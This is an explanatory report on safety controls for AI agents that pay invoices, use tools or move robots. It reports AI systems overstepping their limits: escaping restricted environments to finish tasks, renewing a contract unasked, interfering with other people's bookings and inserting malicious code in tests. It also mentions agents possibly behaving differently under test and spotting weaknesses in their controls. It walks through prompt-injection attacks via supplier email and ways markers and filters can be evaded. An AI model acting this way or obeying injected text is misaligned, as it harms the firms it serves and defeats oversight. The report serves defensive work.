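# Minimum safety controls for AI agents that use tools, spend money or move machines

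## What changes when a language model can act

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A tool is any function that ordinary software runs when the model's output calls it, such as searching a mailbox, changing a database record, making a bank transfer or sending a robot down an aisle. The result goes back to the model, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer.

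A model that only drafts text can be wrong or easily fooled without doing much harm, because a person reads the draft and decides what to do with it. When a model can use tools, its mistakes take effect directly. The operator (the organisation that deploys the agent) therefore replaces that reader with safety controls such as permissions, spending limits, approval steps, isolated computers and stop buttons. Most of these controls come from older computer security, but the way a language model takes in text creates a new difficulty.

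### One turn of the loop

At each step the model works from a single body of text, called its context. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles this text from the operator's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and whatever the agent has retrieved so far. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments. For example, a tool call to make a payment might specify a payee, an amount and a reference.

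At that point nothing has happened yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. The developer's code takes the arguments out of the request, runs the operation and sends the output back. In Anthropic's interface, that output is sent in a user message, the same type that carries the user's own words. The model then receives the whole conversation again, including the new output, and the next turn begins.

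Many controls apply after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. Code in the harness can check the payee against a list and refuse the call, however persuasive the text that led to it. But the operator can't always intervene at this point. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the loop, and the developer usually sees the calls only after they have finished.

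The weak point is what tools return to the agent. When the agent opens a supplier's email, for example, the text enters the same context as the operator's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. David C sees no such remedy for language models, because a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it, and instructions and data are both tokens.

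In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes text that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions. The attack is indirect when the text arrives in something the agent retrieves, such as an email or a web page. Developers can train models to resist these attacks and can mark outside text as data. David C thinks such measures lower the risk but may never remove it.

### A warehouse agent and one email

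Consider a distributor whose warehouse agent reads supplier email, pays invoices and sends a mobile robot to fetch stock. It has six tools.

| Tool | What a call does | How the firm could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Brings emails and attachments into the context | Nothing to undo, unless the contents later leave the firm |
| Look up records | Returns purchase orders, stock levels and suppliers' bank details | As above |
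| Update supplier record | Overwrites a field, such as an account number | Restore the old value, if a log kept it |
| Send email | Sends a message to any address | It cannot |
| Pay invoice | Moves money to the account in the supplier record | Ask the bank for a recall, quickly |
| Dispatch robot | Sends the robot to a shelf to collect goods | Return the goods; it cannot undo a collision |

To get started quickly, the operator has given the agent one login with every permission. The agent can open the whole mailbox, edit any supplier's record and spend all €400,000 in the company account.

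An email arrives from a packaging supplier, saying it has changed banks and asking for payment of the attached €18,400 invoice to go to the new account. The invoice matches a real purchase order. The email contains no hidden text and no command addressed to an AI. An agent that does its job in the obvious way updates the supplier's bank details and pays the invoice.

This type of fraud is much older than agents. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) counts 305,033 incidents worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023, with about $55.5 billion in exposed losses. The FBI lists $3 billion in losses for 2025, second only to investment fraud. It advises businesses to verify any change of account details through a second channel, which can mean calling a number already on file.

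The email may also be true, since suppliers do change banks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, build a general argument on cases like this one. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The wording is the same whether or not the approval exists. If a defence blocks all influence from outside content, the agent will ignore real approvals, but if the defence lets such claims count, an attacker can use a false one. They conclude, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this type without also blocking some legitimate requests.

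The argument depends on the agent having only the text to go on. A phone call to the supplier adds evidence that the sender of the email does not control. A rule about what must happen before money goes to a new account therefore helps the warehouse more than a closer reading of the email.

### Three sources of harm

The €18,400 can be misdirected even when no fraudster is involved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker.

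A clerk might carelessly tell the agent to clear the inbox before the weekend and skip the usual checks, or dishonestly supply the false account number himself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from five countries wrote together, gives an example in which an employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee is not in the privileged IT group.

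The model can also err or overstep when everyone involved is honest. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts. An employee would recognise the new commitment and ask before agreeing to it, and conventional software would stop because the case fell outside its rules. Anthropic has seen its own models break out of a restricted environment to finish a task. In its experience, more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC issued interim advice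 in August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised.

The outside attacker reaches the agent through whatever it reads or connects to. For the warehouse, that means the supplier's email, an attachment, or a tool someone else maintains.

Real cases can fall into more than one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a routine-looking request that contained a harmful step. The agent completed the harmful step in 24 of 25 repeats. The attacker was an outsider to the agent, but the instruction came from its legitimate user, so a defence that looks for departures from what the user asked for would not have detected the attack.

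The division is still useful for checking what a control covers. A filter that searches incoming email for planted instructions won't stop the clerk's bad order or the unwanted renewal. Keeping a password out of the agent's environment prevents it from leaking from there, whatever the cause of the attempt.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights misuses it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its home directory to keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing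 file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and allowed the write, so the billing information was lost.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, objects that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the debugging output. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

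The warehouse agent is in the same position as the compiler. The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, is allowed to email the firm but not to edit its records or move its money. The agent is allowed to do all three. In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access to contracts and payments. The logs look normal because the agent takes every action under its own trusted identity.

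David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that a fix as clean as Hardy's exists for them. He passes on a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under a strict reading, the warehouse agent could do nothing after opening the supplier's email that the supplier could not do. That would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the agent from paying any invoice that arrives by email, which is most of its job. A workable design needs finer restrictions, such as letting the email supply an invoice number and an amount but never an account number.

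### Blast radius, and two types of control

An agent's blast radius is the most harm it can still do despite its enforced limits. OpenAI distinguishes this from the reachable surface, which is all the data, systems, actions and destinations the agent can reach, and from the maximum completed effect, which is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before someone else has to make a decision.

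Some invented figures for the warehouse show how these differ. With no limits, the blast radius of the payment tool is the full €400,000. If the payment service refuses any single transfer above €20,000 and any daily total above €50,000, the firm can lose at most €50,000 a day until someone notices, or €150,000 over a three-day weekend. If a person must also approve each payment above €5,000, the maximum completed effect is still €50,000 a day, because ten payments of €5,000 reach the daily limit without needing approval.

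One permission can also let an agent get around a limit on another. The operator might add a rule that payments go only to accounts already in the supplier records. If the agent can edit those records, it can add the new account number and then pay it, so the rule gives no protection. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination for this reason.

All of these limits are deterministic controls, meaning that ordinary code or hardware enforces them in the same way whatever text has influenced the model. Probabilistic controls work most of the time. They include the model's training, the wording of its instructions, and classifiers (smaller models that flag suspicious text or actions). Anthropic estimates that one such safeguard in its coding agent catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run, which is useful, but about one in six still gets through.

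Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers also learn from their failures. On one benchmark, Anthropic puts the success rate of attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones, in which the attacker revises the attack to suit the defence.

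Deterministic controls have a different weakness, which is that a badly chosen rule gives the same wrong answer every time. The €20,000 limit, for example, will always let the false €18,400 invoice through. Simple code also cannot judge whether an email reads oddly for this supplier, which a model can do reasonably well. OpenAI's guide therefore uses advisory checks to raise doubts and recommend escalation, but warns against relying on them alone where an effect must never happen automatically.

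### Measuring security and usefulness together

Researchers measure a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attacked scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that refuses every request gets the best possible score, zero. So they also report task utility, the share of users' legitimate tasks that the agent completes.

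Much of the evidence on agent defences comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and made-up data. Each test pairs a user task, such as paying the bill in a certain file, with an injection task, which is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it while doing the user task. After the run, ordinary code inspects the simulated world to check whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got any money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) uses, has 949 pairs, and all the added pairs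 are in the workspace setting.

The AgentDojo benchmark measures utility with no attack present, utility under attack, and attack success rate. *CT0* (2026) shows why the attack success rate should be read alongside the other two. In its test, an unguarded agent carried out the attacker's goal in 16 of 64 attacked runs. A fixed pattern-matching filter cut that to zero, but it also cut the number of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task from 42 to 18. Another guard let 2 attacks through and reduced the number of tasks completed with no attack present from 23 to 22. The test was small, with 32 tasks and two fixed attacks, but it suggests that the loss of utility varies a great deal with the guard's design. *Kairos* (2026) found a similar spread among existing defences. Those that only changed the prompt kept the agent useful but barely reduced attack success, while two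 stricter ones left it completing fewer than half of its ordinary tasks.

A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, examined five such benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and found only direct tasks and template attacks not tailored to the task. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, but many evaluations, including the one in *SecOPD*, use a stock attack that comes with it. The case of the changed bank details fits this format badly because the right action depends on a fact the agent has to establish along the way, and the attacker's email looks like ordinary business.

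### Why the minimum rises with the action

A minimum viable set of controls for a class of action is the set an operator must have in place before letting an agent take that kind of action. Each tool is tested separately, so the warehouse agent may be fit to read stock levels but not to make payments. Sometimes no set of controls will be enough. David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and the six agencies currently recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

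An agent that only reads needs the fewest controls. Anthropic observes that an operator can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to a live system. Reading still carries risk, because it brings in outside text and because nobody can take back a disclosure. An agent that can read every supplier's prices and send email to any address could leak those prices, so the minimum controls for reading include limits on what the agent can open and where it can send information.

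Changes that the firm can reverse come next. A wrong stock count does little damage as long as a log holds the old figure and someone spots the error before anyone relies on it. A supplier's account number is just as easy to restore in the database, but if it is wrong, the firm loses money at the next payment. Operators do better to classify a write by what depends on it than by whether the software can undo it.

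With payments, the time for correction shrinks to hours or less. The FBI tells fraud victims to contact their bank immediately and ask for a recall, but banks differ in how much they can do. A log that reveals the fraud days later is little help in recovering the money. Effective controls have to act before the transfer and operate outside the model, because the email may have misled the model.

Mistakes in physical motion are even harder to correct than mistakes in payments, because a person can step into an aisle faster than an agent can complete one turn of its loop, and an injury cannot be undone. Even without an attack, an out-of-date stock record can send a robot into an aisle where someone is working. The robot must therefore carry its own stopping mechanism, which must work when the model is wrong, slow or cut off from the network.

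## Which controls the published guidance agrees on

An operator deciding which controls the warehouse agent needs can consult at least nine published guides, almost all from 2026. Some recommend controls, while others list risks or apply an older security checklist to agents.

The six-agency guidance of May 2026 is one of the most detailed documents. It contains more than a hundred recommendations, sorted by whether the reader is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate published it with two US agencies (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The UK's NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace its interim advice of August, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

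Singapore's government has a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, now at version 1.5. It contains 18 risks and 94 controls, according to LatticeFlow AI's catalogue entry, *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Canada's federal departments have the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Canada's national AI safety institute has also published guidance on containing agents. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes this guidance as a playbook that each organisation can adapt to its own level of risk. Kervin's *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (2026) reports that the guidance covers ways to restrict an agent's access and limit the damage if something goes wrong.

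The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent security and published a summary of the responses. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, says NIST's AI centre found that security concerns are slowing US government agencies' adoption of agents.

The other guides come from companies and nonprofits:

- The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI.
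- OpenAI wrote its August guide for companies that deploy agents, and ends it with a checklist of first actions for heads of security.
- CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) takes the CIS Controls, an established list of security practices from the Center for Internet Security, and interprets them for agents.
- OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work as a source of threats to consider before deployment.

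### Nine controls compared

The table compares four of these guides. A dash means that the guide, or the report of it, does not mention the control.

| Control | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | NCSC's August advice, from Infosecurity Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Filter inputs for planted instructions and check what tools return | Train models to rank instructions by source, and add classifiers | Never let untrusted content authorise a consequential action by itself | Consider prompts when assessing threats |
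| Provenance | Record which sources the agent used | Track where each piece of data came from and enforce rules on it | For tools, but not for text | — |
| Tool allow-list | Approved tools and versions, with regular checks | Directories of vetted tools | An inventory of approved tools, with a gateway to keep out others | For network connections |
| Least privilege | Minimum access for the task, with credentials that expire | Only the actions and resources strictly necessary | Access limited to the task and its duration | Only the resources and credentials the task requires |
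| Agent identity | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent | An open research question | An identity distinct from any employee's | A distinct identity for each agent |
| Isolation | Sandboxes, and separate zones for high-risk agents | Sandboxes, with limits on files and outgoing traffic | Limits on files, network and processes | Robust sandboxes for higher-risk agents, with no network access by default where possible |
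| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Before actions such as sending funds, changing records or contacting customers | Human oversight of higher-risk activity |
| Logging | Comprehensive, and the agent cannot write to the logs | Where appropriate | A minimum set of facts about each action, with little sensitive content | As part of security monitoring |
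| Stop and rollback | Interrupt tasks, and return to a known-good version | Let the user take over; reversibility is a future aim | Stop work, revoke access and repair what changed | Halt activity immediately, cutting network access if necessary |

All four guidance documents include least privilege, isolation, logging, some form of human oversight and some way for a person to step in. Provenance and rollback have the least support.

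The same control can take different forms in different guides. The six agencies want an approved list of tools, for example, while the NCSC's August advice applies allow-lists to network connections. The warehouse could have either list without the other. An approved email tool might still be able to send messages to any address, and a list of network destinations would not limit which supplier records the agent can edit.

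The guides agree on the goal for agent identity but not on whether the means to achieve it exist. The six agencies want each agent to have its own keys, and want systems to refuse any agent not on a trusted register. The Frontier Model Forum points out that today's login and authorisation standards are built for predictable software and a single known user or machine. It lists identity among the questions that need more research.

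Logging conflicts with privacy. The six agencies recommend monitoring everything an agent does, including its internal reasoning, although they admit that the logs can be huge and repetitive. OpenAI would record who started the task, what the agent did, who approved it and what changed, while keeping or copying as little of the underlying content as possible. In the warehouse, a full log would include every supplier's bank details, so the log would need protection.

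Guidance on provenance varies the most. The agencies mainly want a record of sources that people can check later. They also advise that agents consider how trustworthy a source is, which leaves the judgement to the model. OpenAI uses "provenance" to mean the origin of tools and add-on skills. Of the four, only the Frontier Model Forum describes software that enforces rules about the origin of data. Its example is CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into code and tracks where each piece of data came from as the code runs.

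Some of the more popular controls would not prevent the fraud involving the false bank details. A sandbox would not stop the payment, because the agent makes it through a tool it has permission to use. Logging would probably reveal the fraud too late. Least privilege would help if it meant taking away the agent's right to edit supplier records, and OpenAI's checklist calls for an independent check before an agent changes records or sends funds. The rule suggested earlier, that an email may never supply an account number, would also stop the fraud. It is one of the most direct defences in this case, but it is a provenance rule, a type of control that is among the least recommended.

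The Frontier Model Forum also discusses a simpler rule, proposed by some developers, that no agent should be able to read private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world all at once. An attacker can steal private data most easily from an agent that can do all three. The warehouse agent can, and removing its email-sending tool would make it much harder to leak suppliers' prices. The invoice fraud would still work, because it depends on a payment rather than a leak.

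Some controls in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance have no close counterpart in the other three. One forbids agents from changing their own privileges, which is easy to enforce and removes an obvious weakness. Another requires several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, and a person as well for high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents is less convincing for the warehouse, because a second agent that reads the same email may be misled by it too.

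### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The guides differ more seriously on how much access an agent should have once these controls are in place. The six agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Anthropic and OpenAI accept wider access if the operator limits the possible damage.

The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. Existing security evaluations may give different results when the wording changes slightly, and they capture only some of the conditions in a real deployment. The agencies conclude that reliable validation is "nearly impossible" where these gaps remain. Agents may also behave differently during a test. Many failures come from how models, tools and people interact, so checking each component separately can miss them.

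The agencies advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until methods and standards mature. They also note that an agent is only one way to deal with repetitive work. A firm might do better to simplify a low-value process or drop it.

Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic finds that its developers are more productive as a result. It divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Agents can now do work that once needed a person or a team, so Anthropic thinks that firms able to cap the damage would lose too much by not using them.

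A strong boundary also reduces the need for supervision. Anthropic offers developers an isolated environment in which its coding agent can run unattended, without approval for each action. But Anthropic does not think the potential damage can always be capped. In April 2026 it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged that the model could do too much damage.

OpenAI is more concerned that if controls make ordinary work difficult, employees may avoid the approved agent or turn to one that the firm does not govern. It suggests starting with a narrow purpose and extending the agent's access as evidence grows that the limits work. Before each extension, the firm should document how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval.

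A firm can limit some kinds of damage without being able to predict the agent's behaviour. The agencies' doubts about testing apply less to a deterministic control such as the €20,000 transfer limit, but the firm still has to choose the right limit and enforce it correctly. Anthropic's network filter once let data out because an attacker sent it through an approved address. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reviewed several incidents from 2026 and found that in most of them the agent had used network access that someone had granted deliberately or left open by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox.

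The NCSC adds that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. A limit meant to be deterministic can therefore fail if it has a bug or a bad setting, and a more capable agent is more likely to find the fault.

Capping also works better for lost money than for leaks or injuries, which a firm cannot undo. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its example of an agent that reads sensitive customer files and drafts replies. A person can approve each reply before it goes out, but by then the agent has already read the files, and the data might still leave by other routes. OpenAI would therefore limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send. This is fairly close to the agencies' position on confidential data.

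The agencies do not define a low-risk task, and Anthropic and OpenAI give no figure for acceptable damage. On a strict reading of the agencies' advice, the warehouse agent could look up stock and perhaps prepare payments, but a clerk would send them. Under OpenAI's approach, the agent could process routine invoices within tested limits, with an independent check on payments and on any change to a supplier's record. The firm would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining exposure, which was €50,000 a day in the earlier example.

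The agencies leave some room for wider use. They recommend deploying agents in phases, with access and autonomy increasing over time, and they describe approval arrangements for high-stakes actions. Those arrangements may be a precaution in case a low-risk task includes a dangerous step, but they would also suit an organisation that had decided to use agents more widely. The NCSC, one of the six, covers higher-risk deployments directly in its August advice. It tells organisations to work out how much autonomy a system needs and to check regularly that this level still fits their tolerance for risk.

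Other recommendations fall on both sides of this dispute. The Government of Canada favours tightly scoped internal workflows in which public servants authorise anything consequential. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues went further, calling for models capable of hacking to have no internet access by default. The restriction would depend on what a model could do, even if its assigned task were harmless.

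Each side's position matches its incentives. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money when customers give agents more work. The agencies are responsible for security and do not bear the loss when a firm leaves a useful agent switched off.

### What the recommendations rest on

Most of the shared controls come from established security practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat AI systems as IT systems, and their appendix of prerequisites includes least privilege, expiring credentials and a tested incident response plan. CIS begins with safeguards it had already published for other systems. OpenAI tells security leaders that the underlying ideas should be familiar.

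This is good support for controls such as sandboxes and permission checks, which restrict an action whatever led the agent to attempt it, but weaker support for controls that depend on how an agent or its human supervisor behaves. The six agencies caution that arrangements designed for people don't always work for agents. The Frontier Model Forum thinks conventional controls suit the tools and the environment better than the model, which can fail in ways that are hard to predict.

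Expert judgement fills many of the gaps. The Frontier Model Forum based its brief on discussions with security specialists inside and outside its membership, and calls the result preliminary. The six agencies illustrate the main risks with hypothetical scenarios and don't estimate how much any control reduces them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the six-agency, OWASP and Singapore documents as reputable guidance, and also says that experts often disagree about how to address even a single agent's failures or measure how common they are.

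Incidents have also begun to shape the advice, as they did the NCSC's in August. That month, *Cyber roundup* (2026), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, described tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took part in harmful activity. Some tried to insert malicious code into an open software project. The Coalition for Secure AI classes such cases as failures of containment, as distinct from failures of authority. Its example of a failure of authority is a gym-booking agent that interfered with other people's reservations. The agent tried this on the first person on the waiting list, and the booking system accepted the request. A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent needed access to the booking system to do its job.

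Cases like these show that a type of failure can happen, but not how often it happens across all deployments or how many failures a recommended control has prevented.

The guides contain few measurements. Anthropic gives the most figures, but they come from its own products and don't always measure security. For example, after it added a sandbox to its coding agent, permission prompts fell by 84%. That makes the agent much more convenient to use and may help people pay attention to the remaining prompts, but it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks or testing methods.

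The guides are not independent, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. The NCSC helped write the six-agency guidance before issuing its own advice, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is another edition of that guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which cites both companies. The six agencies, the Forum and OpenAI all refer readers to OWASP. Some of this overlap is to be expected when experts read each other's work, but several guides could still repeat the same untested assumption.

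### Legal force and the EU AI Act

None of these guides is a law that a private firm must follow. The six agencies state that their material is general, not legal advice, and should not replace professional advice on important matters. They accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it. Singapore's framework is also voluntary. A customer or insurer could still bind a firm to a recommendation by writing it into a contract.

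The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties depend mainly on what a system is for, not on whether it is an agent. For uses it classes as high-risk, the Act requires several of the controls in the table, including automatic logging and human oversight with a way to interrupt the system. It also requires protection against attackers who exploit the system's weaknesses.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on some practices since February 2025 and duties on developers of general-purpose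 models since August 2025. Neither gives a firm a set of controls for an agent that pays invoices.

Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the warehouse's payment tool would probably fall outside the high-risk duties even after 2027. That could change if the firm also gave the agent work that is on the list, such as assigning tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

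The firm's duties under ordinary law, such as those on personal data and workplace safety, apply whether a person or an agent makes the decision. OpenAI likewise says in its guide that the organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome.

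## Marking outside text as untrusted, and how far models respect the mark

Several published guides rely on the model to treat outside text as untrusted. An operator can support this by marking retrieved text to show its origin, choosing a model whose developer trained it to rank instructions by source, and scanning incoming text with a second model. These controls are all probabilistic, so the case for them depends on measured success rates, which are easy to misread.

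### The supplier's email before and after marking

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes spotlighting, an early method of marking text that came from Microsoft. The harness alters the retrieved text in a way the model can see. The operator's instructions explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

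The alteration can take several forms. Here is one sentence from the packaging supplier's email in each of them.

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `We have changed banks.` |
| Delimiting: symbols at the start and end | `<<We have changed banks.>>` |
| Datamarking: a symbol between all the words | `We^have^changed^banks.` |
| Encoding: the text rewritten in a standard code, here base64 | `V2UgaGF2ZSBjaGFuZ2VkIGJhbmtzLg==` |

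An operator using datamarking might tell the agent that the email has a ^ between its words, and that the agent should take the invoice number and amount from the email but not follow any instructions in it.

Delimiting is the weakest form of marking, because an attacker who learns which symbols the operator uses can imitate them. Hines and colleagues include it only for comparison. They assume that attackers will eventually see the operator's whole prompt, and suggest drawing a new marker at random for each call. Five-character markers drawn from a set of 20 characters allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possibilities, so a leaked marker is of little use against later calls.

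How much the marking helps depends on what the email contains. If a hidden line tells the agent to forward other suppliers' price lists, the model has a good reason to ignore it, since it is an instruction inside marked text. Marking helps less with the email about the new bank account. A model can treat the whole email as information, as the mark requires, and still copy the new account number into the supplier record. To prevent this, the operator would have to add a rule about which facts an email may supply.

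The mark also has to stay attached when text is passed on or stored. Anthropic warns about systems in which one agent reads outside text and reports to another. The second agent may trust the report more than the original because the report came from inside the system. Memory creates a similar problem, since an instruction saved in an agent's notes is loaded again every time the agent starts. If the warehouse agent saves a note on Monday that the packaging supplier has a new account, the note it reads on Friday may not show that the claim came from an unverified email.

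### What the first tests measured

To test spotlighting, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They gave these to three OpenAI models, the newest being the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and asked for summaries or answers to questions. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a normal summary that also mentioned the instruction counted as a failed attack.

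With no defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo was summarising. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, and adding delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for questions, and encoding reduced it to 0.0% and 1.8% respectively.

Datamarking did not measurably lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them badly because the model made mistakes decoding the text. GPT-4 performed much better with encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

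These effects are large, but the attack was simple and always had the same aim. The models had no tools, and nobody revised the attacks after seeing the defence. Adding a few examples of attacks to the prompt, with the correct response to each, cut the attacks' success rate to below 5%. Hines and colleagues cautioned that this result might not carry over to new attacks, because the examples resembled the attacks in the test.

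They also say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. One explanation is that the model learns where the text came from and gives it less authority. Google's Gemini team tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attack's trigger words, while leaving the model able to summarise the email. If that is the main effect, the model is having trouble reading the attack rather than respecting the mark, and an attack that stays readable may still work.

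Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to early telephone networks, which sent routing signals and voices down the same line. Some callers imitated the signals to make free calls, and telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel for instructions, and Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to add one. Spotlighting makes outside text look different from instructions, but the model still receives both in the same input.

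### Ranking instructions by source

With spotlighting, the developer tells the model in the prompt which text to distrust. With an instruction hierarchy, the developer teaches the model a similar lesson through training. The developer ranks the sources of text, usually with the operator above the user and the user above anything a tool returns, then trains the model on conversations where the sources conflict, rewarding it for following the higher-ranked one. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have implemented such hierarchies, and that some use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make agents prioritize security in their reasoning.

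A ranking of instructions only helps when they conflict. If the warehouse's operator has written "never change bank details because of an email", that rule outranks the supplier's request, and a well-trained model will usually follow it. Without that rule, the email doesn't conflict with the operator's instruction to pay invoices, because it only specifies where to send the money.

Models may also learn some parts of the ranking better than others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which matter most for an agent that reads supplier email. Two related models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks. The 75-fold gap between Sol's two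 rates is only a rough guide, because the two tests were different and the direct attacks came from OpenAI's own automated attacker.

Resisting injected instructions is also a different skill from doubting a false claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect prompt injection. But in Anthropic's behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. The audit did not involve suppliers' bank accounts, but this weakness is similar to the one the fraudulent email exploits.

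### Scanning text before the model reads it

Developers train classifiers on known attacks to detect prompt injection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, classifiers can check the inputs, outputs and activations of the agent's model. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it runs.

In two of its products, Anthropic routes tool calls through software that can inspect the results before they enter the model's context. The classifier that scans the results can be small and fast because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning. Scanning adds a delay, and Anthropic accepts that some attacks will be missed, but it prefers to scan results as they arrive. Once a hostile tool result has misled the agent, the log contains only a successful call that the agent had permission to make, so an investigator may find no sign of the attack.

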